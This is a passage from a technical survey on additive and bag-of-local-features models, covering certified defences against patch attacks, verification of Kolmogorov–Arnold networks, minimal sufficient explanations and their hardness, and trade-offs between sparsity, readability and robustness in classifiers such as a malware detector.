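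Image classifiers can use a similar structure with overlapping groups. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built models called BagNets, which score every small square window of an image for every class and average the scores to classify the image. They started from ResNet-50, a standard deep image classifier, and replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that each unit in the last layer responds to a window only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

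Pixels can interact in any way the network can learn, but only if they share a window. A picture of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle, because the model cannot detect a frame between the wheels.

This restriction reduces accuracy less than one might expect. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, the model ranked the correct class in its top five for 80.5% of images when it used 17-pixel windows and 87.6% when it used 33-pixel windows. The first figure matches AlexNet, an influential early deep network. Brendel and Bethge also tested how far apart two changes to an image must be before their effects on an ordinary network simply add up. They found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart in VGG-16, another deep classifier, but more in newer, more accurate networks.

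### Certificates against a sticker

A localised patch attack replaces the pixels in one small region of an image, as a sticker on a road sign might. The attacker chooses the patch's position and contents. In ResNet-50, a unit in the last layer can respond to a region 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole image, so the patch can influence almost every unit. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found in *PatchGuard* that ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of ImageNet photographs when a patch covered 3% of the pixels.

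In a BagNet, the patch touches only some of the windows. It touches at most (p + r − 1)/s windows in each direction, rounded up, where p is the width of the patch in pixels, r is the width of a window and s is the distance between the starts of neighbouring windows. A 3% patch on an image 224 pixels wide is about 39 pixels wide. With 17-pixel windows starting 8 pixels apart, it touches at most 7 × 7 = 49 of the 676 windows.

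Averaging the window scores is still not safe, because a single window with an enormous score could outweigh all the others. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by clipping the evidence from each window. If each window's evidence for a class must lie between 0 and 1, the patch can remove at most 49 points from the correct class and add at most 49 to a rival, so a lead of more than 98 points guarantees the decision. Checking each patch position separately gives a tighter certificate, because it uses the actual evidence in the affected windows.

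Xiang and colleagues instead delete the most suspicious region. For each class, their method sets negative evidence to zero, then removes the block of windows with the most evidence. The block is as large as the set of windows that a patch could affect. The method then predicts the class with the most remaining evidence.

The attacker gains nothing by inflating a rival's score. If the method deletes the attacked block, only evidence from untouched windows remains. If it deletes another block, that block must have held at least as much evidence as the attacked one, so the remaining total is no higher than if the attacked block had been deleted. When the two blocks overlap, the same argument applies to the parts they don't share.

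To issue a certificate, the verifier checks every position of the patch. Suppose a rival class can keep at most the 30 points it gets from windows outside the patch. The correct class starts with 100 points. The patch can erase 15 of them, and the method may delete up to 20 more from the strongest remaining block. The correct class therefore keeps at least 65 points, more than the rival's 30, so the patch cannot change the decision. The check is sound but incomplete, because it assumes that the attacker can choose any evidence for the affected windows, and the network might not be able to produce those values.

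The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. De-randomized smoothing classifies many narrow bands of an image and counts their votes, so it too limits how many votes a patch can affect.

| Method | ImageNette, 2% patch | ImageNet, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | Not feasible | Not feasible | 30.8 (47.8) |
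| Clipped BagNet | 60.9 (94.9) | 7.1 (49.5) | 9.3 (84.2) |
| BagNet with masking | 86.7 (95.0) | 26.0 (54.6) | 47.3 (83.9) |
| De-randomized smoothing | 79.1 (92.1) | 14.0 (44.4) | 56.2 (83.9) |
| De-randomized smoothing with masking | 79.9 (92.1) | 15.7 (43.6) | 57.7 (84.6) |

How a model combines its local evidence greatly affects how many images it can certify. Clipping and masking both use BagNets of similar accuracy, but masking certified more than three times as many ImageNet photographs. However, masking makes the model less additive, because the region it removes depends on all the windows.

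Training for the certificate improved the results further. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) introduces BagCert, which trains a network with small windows on a loss derived from the certification condition. On CIFAR-10, BagCert had a certified accuracy of 60% against 5 × 5 pixel patches (2.4% of the image) and an ordinary accuracy of 86%. *DetectorGuard* (2021) applies small windows and clipping to object detectors, where the attacker tries to hide an object. It also notes that masking has limited robustness to several patches at once. All these figures date from 2020 and 2021, so they do not represent the current limit of patch defences.

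### Why a patch certificate is narrow

A BagNet's structure gives no comparable guarantee against small changes to every pixel. In an ℓ∞ box, the attacker can alter all the windows at once, so every window's score may change. The verifier would have to bound each of these scores, which come from a deep network. Neighbouring windows also share pixels, so even adding up the exact minimum for each window would give only a lower bound on the minimum of the summed score.

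An ℓ0 limit, which caps the number of changed pixels, is no easier, because the attacker can scatter them. With 17-pixel windows spaced 8 pixels apart, one well-placed pixel lies in nine windows, and 81 such pixels can reach all 676 windows. A solid 39 × 39 patch changes about 19 times as many pixels but reaches only 49 windows.

The explanations are also narrower than those of a model with one curve per feature. A BagNet produces a heat map that shows exactly how much each window contributed to the decision. Brendel and Bethge found from these maps that their model recognised tench, a kind of fish, partly from fingers, because anglers often hold the fish in photographs. In another image, green pieces of cucumber caused the model to predict a Granny Smith apple. But the map does not explain how the network turned a window's pixels into a score, and unlike a shape plot, it describes only one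 input. Brendel and Bethge therefore use "interpretability" to mean only that a person can follow how the model combines the evidence from different windows.

### Stacking additive layers

Additive models can also represent interactions if one is placed on top of another. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem states that any continuous function of n features on a box can be written as

f(x) = Σj ψj(φ1j(x1) + φ2j(x2) + … + φnj(xn)),

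where every ψ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. Each sum in brackets is an additive model, and the outer functions make up a second additive model that takes those sums as inputs. The product of two features, for example, equals ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)².

The second layer removes the separability because its inputs all depend on the same features. Suppose x1 and x2 both range from 0 to 1, and the model computes their product as ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4. The sum lies between 0 and 2 and the difference between −1 and 1, so bounding them separately places the product between −0.25 and 1. The true minimum is 0, since a value of −0.25 would require both features to be 0 and also to differ by 1.

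Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) stack layers of this kind and learn the curves from data. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes interval bound propagation for them. Within a layer, the bound on each output is the sum of one-dimensional minima, exactly as in an additive model. Passing these ranges to the next layer adds the same kind of slack as in an ordinary network.

Heiderich, Schumacher and Huber found in *Training and Verifying robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that KANs remain vulnerable to attack, and proposed a training method based on Lipschitz constants. Meymani and Razavi-Far tested three image classifiers that contain KAN layers. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers were 76% to 86% accurate on unaltered images, but less than 8% accurate under a repeated-gradient-step attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. Training on attacked images raised accuracy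 under the same attack to about 55% for the best model, though this figure is not a certificate.

Meymani and Razavi-Far report certificates from randomized smoothing. The best model on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 79.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, and an average certified radius of 1.18. The average is not a valid guarantee, because they used 64 noisy samples per image and made no allowance for sampling error. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the radius certified at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.32, even if the model classifies all 64 samples the same way.

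### Verifying Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, write that interval bound propagation is the only other method that applies directly to the networks they study, but tends to give very coarse bounds. They instead replace each learned activation function with a few straight segments and an allowance for the approximation error. A mixed-integer solver can then bound the network's output.

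More segments reduce the error but make the problem harder to solve, so Schwartz and colleagues fix the total number and divide it among the curves, giving more to those whose errors could affect the output more. Choosing the division is another version of the knapsack problem, but the numbers are small enough to solve it with dynamic programming.

With an average of five segments per curve, the method usually gave narrower output ranges than interval bounds. For a weather model with about 22,200 parameters and inputs within 0.01 of zero, it reduced the width of the range from 0.715 to 0.511. But for a model that controls a prosthetic limb, it increased the width from 0.752 to 0.792. The solver ran out of time on a network with 53,200 parameters unless the curves had very few segments.

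Much of the remaining width probably comes from approximating the curves. In a test network made of a single curve with one input, shrinking the input interval by a factor of ten narrowed the output range only from 1.33 to 1.05. An exact search of one curve, as in an additive model, would have no approximation error.

Simplifying the network before passing it to a solver can help. *Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhang et al., 2025) does this by pruning KAN controllers and replacing learned curves with formulas. Another option, which Schwartz and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, is to make every curve monotone. The network's lowest and highest outputs in a box are then at two known corners, so two evaluations give the exact range however many layers there are. Such a network can represent interactions, including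 the product of two positive features, but not exclusive-or, where raising one feature has to increase the score for some inputs and lower it for others.

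## Can a certificate show which features a decision rests on?

A robustness certificate covers changes to every feature at once. A verifier can instead hold some features at their actual values and check whether the decision stays the same for all allowed values of the rest. If the decision never changes, the held features are a sufficient explanation. The set of all features is always sufficient, and the empty set is sufficient exactly when the decision is robust. Researchers look for small sufficient sets.

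### Smallest sets and sets that cannot be trimmed

The three-feature model used earlier has a margin of 1.2 and full-range drops of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. Letting all three features vary could reduce the margin by 2.1, so the decision isn't robust to arbitrary changes. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first gives a sufficient set. Freeing feature 3 reduces the margin by up to 0.5, and freeing feature 2 as well brings the reduction to 1.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1. With both free, feature 1 has to stay fixed, and fixing it is enough to guarantee the decision.

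Holding features 2 and 3 fixed is also sufficient, because feature 1 alone can remove only 1.0. Freeing either one could raise the total removed to 1.6 or 1.5, so both must stay in the set, even though it is twice the size of the smallest one. In the literature, a sufficient set is "subset-minimal" if no feature can be dropped from it, and "cardinally-minimal" if no other sufficient set is smaller.

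The standard method for general neural networks starts with every feature held fixed and tries to free them one at a time, using a verifier to check each time whether the decision is still guaranteed. It always ends with a set from which no feature can be freed without losing the guarantee, but the set it finds depends on the order. In this example, trying feature 1 first leads to the larger set and trying feature 3 first leads to the smaller one.

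Choosing which features to free is like a Knapsack problem in which every item has the same value, since the features' drops must fit within the margin and each feature counts equally towards the size of the explanation. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, prove that sorting the drops is therefore enough to solve it. Their proof is for linear and naive Bayes classifiers, but it uses only the drops, so it holds for any additive model in a box.

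To prove this, suppose a sufficient set holds one feature fixed and leaves free another with a larger drop. Swapping the two lowers the total drop of the free features, so the new set is also sufficient and has the same size. Repeating the swap turns any sufficient set of k features into the set with the k largest drops, so if that set is not sufficient, no other set of k features is.

In one of their examples, a model predicts whether a listener is young or old from which of four radio stations the person likes. The margin is 2.56, and the drops for the four stations are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. Freeing the last two stations lowers the score by at most 2.49, just under the margin, so the first two stations form a smallest sufficient explanation.

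### Finding the smallest set in a neural additive model

For splines and staircases, a program can compute every drop exactly, so it only has to sort the drops and keep a running total. For NAMs, Bassan and colleagues compute a range for each drop and narrow it with the parallel binary searches described earlier. The searches stop when no two ranges overlap, because that is enough to determine the order of the drops.

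The second stage finds how many features to hold. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so as the held set grows in sorted order, it changes from insufficient to sufficient only once. A binary search finds that point with about log n verification queries on the whole model. For 30 features, it takes about five queries, compared with 30 for the trimming method and up to a billion for searching every subset.

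The first stage is slow when two drops are nearly equal. In the trained models, the closest pairs needed a precision of about 10⁻⁸, which takes 27 halvings of a range of width 1. But three queries per feature were often enough. When a query fails, the verifier sometimes returns a counterexample, and the component's value there is often close to the true minimum.

Bassan and colleagues state their result for any ℓp ball, but the proof adds up separate minima, which is valid only for a box. Take an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and a margin of 1.5. Feature A can lower the margin by 1.0 if it moves by 0.5, and features B and C can each lower it by 0.9 if they move by 0.3. Holding A fixed, which has the largest drop, isn't enough, because the attacker can still move both B and C. Holding B fixed is enough, because the attacker can then move only A or C, not both. Sorting features by their drops would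 therefore select two features when one is sufficient. The experiments all used boxes, so this mistake does not affect them.

The next table compares the average number of features held, with average run times in brackets. Both trimming methods use the same verifier. One tries the features in a fixed order, and the other starts with the ones the output is least sensitive to.

| Dataset and number of features | Sorting | Trimming, fixed order | Trimming, least sensitive first |
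|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 30 | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit, 20 | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| HELOC, 23 | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

Sorting gave the smallest sets on all three datasets, as it is guaranteed to, but it was the slowest method on HELOC. On the credit data, trimming in a good order gave sets almost as small. The trimming methods' large sets on the breast-cancer data are probably unfinished, because their average run times exceed the 600-second limit. The averages cover only 50 inputs per dataset and exclude trivial cases, such as those where the explanation contained every feature.

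The answers also depend heavily on ε, so a sufficient explanation means little unless the allowed changes are stated with it. On HELOC, the average set size grew from 2.8 features at ε = 0.1 to 5.6 at ε = 0.5. On the breast-cancer data, it grew from 4.0 at ε = 0.01 to 9.8 at ε = 0.5.

### How a shape plot can mislead

A small change in a feature can reverse a decision if the feature's curve falls steeply near the applicant's value, even if the feature contributes nothing at that value. Someone who looks only at the height of each curve on a shape plot can therefore misjudge which features secure the decision. Bassan and colleagues give an example from the HELOC credit data in which feature 1 appears to settle a positive decision by itself, but small changes in feature 15 or feature 18 can reverse it. A feature that contributes +0.9 poses no risk if its curve is flat nearby.

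That mistake is possible even when the plot is accurate. Plots drawn from sampled points can also miss dips. In the sampling test described earlier, most of the resulting sets failed verification. The sets were also too small, because they left out features that the guarantee needed. They averaged 2.7 features on the credit data and 3.0 on HELOC, compared with 3.8 and 5.6 for the verified sets.

However, narrow dips probably do not explain most of those failures. With ε = 0.5, 1,000 evenly spaced points are 0.001 apart, so even a curve with a slope of 100 could dip by at most 0.05 between neighboring points. Many failures may come from the second stage, where a query covers several features and 1,000 points are too few to cover the combinations. Sampling each component separately and adding up the lowest values would probably be much more accurate, though it would still not be a proof.

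### Why interactions make the search harder

Refaeli and colleagues extend the question to NAMs whose terms can depend on several features. Their main negative result is that finding a smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if each term involves at most a constant number of features. The class Σ₂ᵖ includes problems of deciding whether some choice works in every possible case. Here, the choice is which features to hold fixed, and the cases are the possible values of the others. Under standard assumptions, even a polynomial number of calls to a complete verifier would not be enough to find a smallest set in the worst case.

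The proof has a gap. It starts from a logic problem in which no clause has more than d variables, yet one clause contains every variable. The whole problem then has at most d variables, so a computer can try every case. A different construction shows that the theorem is still true. It starts from a standard Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem with two groups of true-or-false variables, u and v, and a list of clauses that each join three variables or their negations by "and". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the u variables makes at least one clause true for every setting of the v variables.

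1. Each u becomes two features, one for "true" and one for "false", and each v becomes one feature. All of them start at 1, and the attacker can set any free feature to 0.
2. Each clause becomes a term that adds 1 when the clause holds. Where the clause contains "not u", the term uses the "false" feature of that u.
3. For each u, another term subtracts a large amount if both of its features are 0.
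4. The constant is −½, and a spare feature adds 1 while it is on, so the original score is positive.

If an explanation can contain only as many features as there are u variables, it must contain one of the two features for each u variable, which sets that variable's value. The attacker switches off the spare feature and the unchosen u features, then picks the values of the v features. The decision is guaranteed exactly when, given the chosen u values, every setting of the v variables makes at least one clause true.

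No term here uses more than three features. A helper feature for each clause lets pair terms replace its three-way term, so the search is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for models whose terms use at most two features.

### Two ways around the hardness

The first way is to require a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. Refaeli and colleagues call a set of features strongly sufficient if fixing them preserves the decision even when terms that share a free feature can each use a different value for it. In their earlier example of two terms that share x2, fixing x1 and x3 is sufficient because the score is then always 1, but it is not strongly sufficient because the terms could use different values of x2 and give a score of −4.

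Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, so the guarantee is sound. However, the smallest strongly sufficient set may be larger than the smallest ordinarily sufficient one.

If the terms are allowed to vary separately, their worst-case drops add up again. For each term, the algorithm bounds the drop for every combination of its features that could be free (three combinations for a pair). The drop from freeing one feature depends on whether its partner is free, so the algorithm chooses the set with an integer-programming solver instead of by sorting. The solver runs once with the lower limits on the drops and once with the upper limits. If both solutions have the same size, the one from the upper limits is a smallest strongly sufficient set. Otherwise, the verifier narrows the ranges and the solver tries again.

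The second way needs no stronger guarantee, but it requires sparse interactions. The algorithm merges all terms that share features, directly or through a chain of other terms, into one group. The groups then share no features, so in a box, strong sufficiency across groups is the same as ordinary sufficiency. The method therefore finds a true smallest set. The number of combinations to bound doubles with each feature added to a group, so the groups have to be small.

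Such groups can arise from data. Refaeli and colleagues detected interactions in ordinary networks and built models from them. The largest group had four of the eight features in a diabetes dataset and at most four of the 13 in a heart-disease dataset. The models were 72.7% and 83.6% accurate, about three percentage points below the original networks.

### Results on nine datasets

The experiments used models with pair terms and a box of ε = 0.1. The table gives the average size of each explanation as a percentage of all features. "Trimmed" is the better of two trimming methods applied to the same model.

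| Dataset | All pairs, strong | All pairs, trimmed | Sparse, smallest | Sparse, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 25.7 | 45.2 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| Bike sharing | 33.5 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| California housing | 19.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 50.6 | 39.9 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Diabetes | 10.2 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| German credit | 64.9 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 54.8 |
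| Heart disease | 29.1 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| HELOC | 38.4 | 72.0 | 21.1 | 55.2 |

The strong version gave the smallest average set on four of the nine datasets, but it was faster than both trimming methods on eight. The sparse version gave the smallest sets on all nine and was fastest on seven. Its sets were much smaller than the others on German credit and HELOC, but barely smaller on California housing. Some of the largest gaps in size probably reflect speed, because the trimming methods often ran for about an hour per case. On the German credit model with all pairs, the fixed-order method finished only four of 200 cases.

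In an exhaustive search on the two datasets with eight features, the stronger guarantee required more features on average. The smallest ordinary sets averaged 0.62 features on diabetes and 1.26 on California housing, while the smallest strong sets averaged 0.82 and 1.57.

The accuracy gains that Refaeli and colleagues report from adding interactions are modest, although they describe these models as "significantly more accurate than standard NAMs". They compared accuracy with plain NAMs on four of the nine datasets. On California housing, accuracy rose from 86.2% for the plain NAM to 87.8% for the sparse model and 88.9% for the model with all pairs. On COMPAS, it rose from 66.5% to 68.0% for the sparse model and 67.4% for the model with all pairs. The larger COMPAS gain amounts to about 16 more correct predictions in a test set of 1,056 people. Accuracy also improved on bike sharing, and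 all three models tied on heart disease.

Explanations took much longer to compute for models with interactions. On bike sharing, the average time was under two seconds for the plain NAM and four minutes for the sparse model. Allowing terms of up to four features raised the sparse model's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the algorithm then produced a usable explanation for only 32% of test cases within an hour.

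### Is the smallest set what a person needs?

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites cognitive research which found that people generally prefer short explanations, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) calls size a crucial factor in whether sufficient sets help. The second paper describes a way to make these sets smaller by requiring the decision to hold for most values of the free features instead of all of them, which gives up the worst-case guarantee.

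Some evidence suggests that sufficient conditions help people predict a model's behaviour. In a user study in *Beyond Attribution* (2024), participants judged whether an image classifier would give new images the same label. Those who saw sufficient conditions were 8.1% more precise than those who saw importance scores. The conditions came from a sampling method, so the study doesn't show whether proving that a condition is sufficient or minimal would help people further.

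A decision often has several smallest sets. With ε = 0.15, the worst-case drops in the three-feature model are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which together exceed the margin only when all three features vary. Holding any one feature fixed is therefore enough to guarantee the decision, so a program's choice to report "feature 1" is arbitrary. *ReasonX* (2026) makes the same objection to sufficient sets in general. Across 37 datasets, Marques-Silva and colleagues found an average of about 29,200 untrimmable explanations per decision, even though they stopped counting at a million.

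The choice can affect what a reader concludes from the explanation. For one heart-disease patient whom the model classified as healthy, Refaeli and colleagues' strong version contained five features: chest-pain type, resting ECG, exercise-induced angina, the slope of part of the ECG during exercise, and thalassemia status. The trimming method's version contained eight, without thalassemia status. Both sets guarantee the same decision, so a doctor who saw only the first might wrongly conclude that the decision depends on the thalassemia result. Refaeli and colleagues add that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but the proof covers only strongly sufficient sets, so an ordinary sufficient set that small could still exist.

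A sufficient set also doesn't show whether its features count for or against the decision. Feature 3 in the running example contributes −0.3 to a positive decision, yet at ε = 0.15 it is a smallest sufficient set by itself, because holding it fixed keeps it from lowering the score further. The shape plots show the direction and size of each feature's contribution. If the decision is robust, the smallest sufficient set is empty, however strongly some features contributed to the score. This is why the average set for the diabetes data above contains less than one feature.

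Allowing larger changes to the features avoids empty answers but produces longer ones. When Refaeli and colleagues let the features in the heart-disease data vary over their full ranges, the average strongly sufficient set grew from 29% of the features to 61%, or about eight of 13. Some of the resulting feature combinations may be impossible. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) points out that ignoring constraints between features can make explanations redundant or superfluous.

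A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what would change the decision. A sufficient set instead gives the facts that would keep the application rejected even if everything else improved. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction for a vehicle that crashes. Knowing which obstacles are sufficient to reproduce the crash helps engineers generate more failed tests, but to prevent the crash they need to know which obstacles to change.

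A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can reverse a decision if changed. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) explains that any reversal must change at least one feature from every sufficient set. In the running example with full-range changes, the sufficient sets that cannot be trimmed are feature 1 alone and features 2 and 3 together. A reversal must therefore change feature 1 and at least one of features 2 and 3, and the drops confirm that changing feature 1 with either one is enough.

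For an additive model in a box, the same sorted list gives a smallest set of each kind. Refaeli and colleagues' sparse method can also find smallest contrastive sets, but strong sufficiency cannot be adapted in the same way. If two terms reverse the decision only by using different values of the same feature, no real input produces that reversal. Even a valid contrastive set may be useless to an applicant if it includes a feature they cannot change, such as age. The set also does not show how far each feature has to move, so the applicant needs the shape plots for that.

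## When do readability and certified robustness conflict?

An additive model is easier to read if it has only a few components, but an attacker then needs to change fewer features to undo a correct decision. Suppose k features each contribute +1 to a correct decision, the constant is zero, and an attacker who changes a feature can turn its contribution into −1. Each changed feature lowers the margin by 2, so changing k/2 of them brings the margin to zero. That takes two changes in a model with four features and 50 in a model with 100.

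Short explanations of single decisions have the same drawback. Let M be the margin and T the sum of all the features' full-range drops. The smallest sufficient explanation consists of the features with the largest drops, with just enough of them included that the remaining features' drops total less than M. If T is at least 2M, the drops of the features in the explanation total more than M, so an attacker can flip the decision by changing only those features. For example, if three features are enough to explain a decision, changing at most three features can reverse it. T is at least 2M whenever the constant is zero and the attacker can reverse every contribution in full. The rule does not apply to the three-feature model used earlier, where T is 2.1 and 2M is 2.4. In that model, one feature explains the decision, but an attacker must change two to flip it.

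### Evenly spread weights in a malware detector

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin adds up one weight for each feature it finds in an app, such as a requested permission, a call to a system function or a network address. The attacker could add any feature and, in a stronger version, also remove features from the code. The attack changed the features with the largest weights first. This is the best possible attack on a linear model, so the results are exact for this threat model.

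Changing K features lowers the score by at most K times the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues therefore capped the size of every weight during training, which forces the model to spread its score over more features. The largest weight fell from about 2.5 to 0.5. At a 1% false-alarm rate, changing two features cut the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%. The capped detector's rate fell to 60% only after 15 changes, and without an attack it was only slightly lower than the ordinary detector's.

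However, the capped model is harder to explain. Drebin justifies each decision by listing the features that contributed most, but the capped model gives almost all its features the same absolute weight. The five features that the attack most often changed carried 0.86% of the total absolute weight in the ordinary model and 0.15% in the capped one. Demontis and colleagues call this an "implicit trade-off" between security and sparsity.

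Spreading the weights protects the detector only against a limited number of changes. After enough changes, a malicious app has nearly the same features as a harmless one, and no classifier can tell them apart. But an attacker who has to make many changes is also more likely to break the app.

### When sparsity helps

The advantage of using many features depends on the threat model. Suppose four features each equal the true class, +1 or −1. One model uses a single feature with a weight of 1, and another uses all four with a weight of 0.25 each. Both have a margin of 1.

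| Allowed change | Worst-case drop, one feature | Worst-case drop, four features |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite one feature | 2 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 ball, ε = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 ball, ε = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Box, ε = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under box perturbations, spreading the weight over equally good features makes no difference to robustness, but adding a weak feature can reduce it. If a fifth feature adds 0.05 to the average margin but has a worst-case drop of 0.1, it makes the model more accurate and less robust, as in Nakkiran's task. Leaving such features out makes the model sparser and more robust.

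*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that, for linear regression, Lasso gives the same model as training against worst-case noise. Lasso adds a penalty of c times the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The noise can alter each feature's column of training values by a vector of length up to c, independently of the other columns. The most damaging noise aligns every column's alteration with the model's current errors. Each feature i then adds c·|wi| to the length of the error vector, which is the most the triangle inequality allows. A feature therefore keeps a non-zero weight only if using it reduces the error by more than the noise increases it.

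The limit on this noise applies to each column, whereas a box limits each value. The same proof covers the box if training minimises the largest error instead of the length of the error vector. If the features share a noise budget, the penalty becomes the dual norm of the weights. For attacks that concentrate on a few features, that norm is the largest weight, which Demontis and colleagues capped. So under the same theory, whether a model should use few features or many depends on the kind of attacker.

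### Switching between near-equal models

Sparse training also has a weakness involving the training data rather than the input. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) proves that a learning algorithm cannot be both sparse and stable under small changes to its training set. Lasso is therefore unstable, while regression with an ℓ2 penalty is stable but not sparse. A certificate applies to a model that is already trained, so this instability does not make any particular sparse model fragile. But retraining on slightly different data may select different features, which would require new shape plots and certificates.

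*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists stability as a strength of a single sparse model. The theorem it cites does not support this claim, because the theorem is about regularised kernel methods, whose penalty does not set weights to zero.

They mainly study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training objective is within a small tolerance of the best. They computed this set for sparse decision trees on three datasets about reoffending and credit, then attacked each tree by flipping one yes-or-no feature per person. Accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for every tree but one.

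Additive models can be less fragile than this. In a tree, changing one feature can send an input down a different branch, so the model skips the remaining tests on the original branch. In an additive model, the other components still count, and changing one feature can flip the decision only if that feature's contribution drops by more than the margin. Still, Wang and colleagues' stump ensembles did about as badly on two medical datasets when an attacker could change one feature to any value.

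Hsu and colleagues propose switching to another model in the set after an attack. On all six datasets they tested, trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree tended to be more accurate on the altered inputs. For linear models, they derive that an ℓ2 attack of size η on one model lowers the margin of another with weights w by exactly η·‖w‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. At 60 degrees, the attack lowers the second model's margin half as much as an attack of the same size designed for that model.

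But that second attack is still possible, and it lowers the margin by the full η·‖w‖. Switching helps only until the attacker learns which model is in use, and it raises certified accuracy only if the new model has larger margins relative to its worst-case drops. Even against an outdated attack, switching can give only partial protection. In a test with ten image classifiers, average accuracy was 97% on clean images. On images altered to attack one of the classifiers, it was 44% for that classifier and 62% for the other nine.

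Averaging several additive models changes the worst case. The average is also additive, so a verifier can certify it in the usual way. Demontis and colleagues tested an average of 50 linear detectors, each trained on a random half of the features. The largest weight fell from about 2.5 to 1, and the averaged detector had the highest detection rate on unaltered apps. But an average uses every feature that any of its members use, so averaging sparse models loses some of their sparsity.

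### Correlated features

Near-equal models are common when one feature's component can replace a combination of the others, a condition called concurvity. Zhang and colleagues give a simulated example in which the outcome depends on X1, X5 and X6, but X5 nearly equals the square of X3. A NAM trained on X1, X5 and X6 had a typical error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 for one trained on X1, X3 and X6, and the results varied by about 0.01 between runs. The first model's plots make X5 look important and leave out X3, while the second model's plots make X3 look important and leave out X5.

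A verifier can compute valid bounds for both models, but the bounds differ. The true effect of X5 is its cube, which is roughly the sixth power of X3. Suppose the first NAM learns the cube of X5 exactly and the second learns the sixth power of X3 exactly. If both features are at 1 and can fall by 0.05, the prediction can drop by 0.14 in the first model and 0.26 in the second. The first model's bound also does not account for changes to X3, even though a real change in X3 would alter X5.

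Robust training can remove some of this ambiguity. When two features are always equal in the training data, it rules out cancelling components such as the earlier 5·x1 − 4·x2, which are also the most likely to mislead a reader. If the two features' weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, every split has the same worst-case drop in a box. In an ℓ2 ball, an equal split is best, with a drop of 0.71ε compared with ε for a single feature. A penalty on correlated components instead leads the model to keep only one of the features, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the choice between them is arbitrary. The resulting model is easier to read, but an attacker needs to alter only one feature.

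A developer can also look at the whole set of good models. For additive models with fixed bins, Zhong and colleagues approximate this set by an ellipsoid in the space of bin heights, then calculate the smallest and largest importance each feature has within it. A wide range means the data do not determine how much the feature matters. The same ellipsoid could help find a more robust model, because the minimum margin over a fixed box is a concave function of the bin heights, which makes minimizing robust loss over the ellipsoid a convex problem.

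### Monotone components

Monotone components are easier both to verify and to read. A verifier can bound them by evaluating them at one end of the interval, and a loan officer can check that risk never falls as debt rises.

Monotonicity gives a much stronger guarantee when an attacker can change features in only one direction. Demontis and colleagues explain that malware writers can usually add features safely, for instance by inserting code that never runs, but removing a permission would disable part of the app. If adding a feature can never lower the malware score, then every malicious app the detector flags is certified to stay flagged however many features the attacker adds, and no computation is needed to verify this.

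Ordinary Drebin has no such protection. The attack on it worked mostly by adding features with negative weights, which count as evidence that an app is harmless. One was a permission to use stored credentials, which appears in only 0.05% of malware.

Monotonicity reduces accuracy because the detector can no longer use any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. Suppose a harmless app contains everything that a malicious app contains, plus a well-known software library. A monotone detector that flags the malicious app must also flag the harmless one. But any detector that resists additions has this problem, since the malware writer can add the library to the malicious app.

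No detector does better against unlimited additions than the best monotone one. Any detector can be converted into a new one that flags an app only if the original detector flags it and every app made by adding features to it. The new detector raises no extra false alarms and catches all the malware that the original catches regardless of what is added. It is also monotone, because any app that can be made by adding to an enlarged app can also be made by adding to the smaller one. However, it may depend on interactions between features, so requiring the detector to be additive as well can reduce accuracy further.

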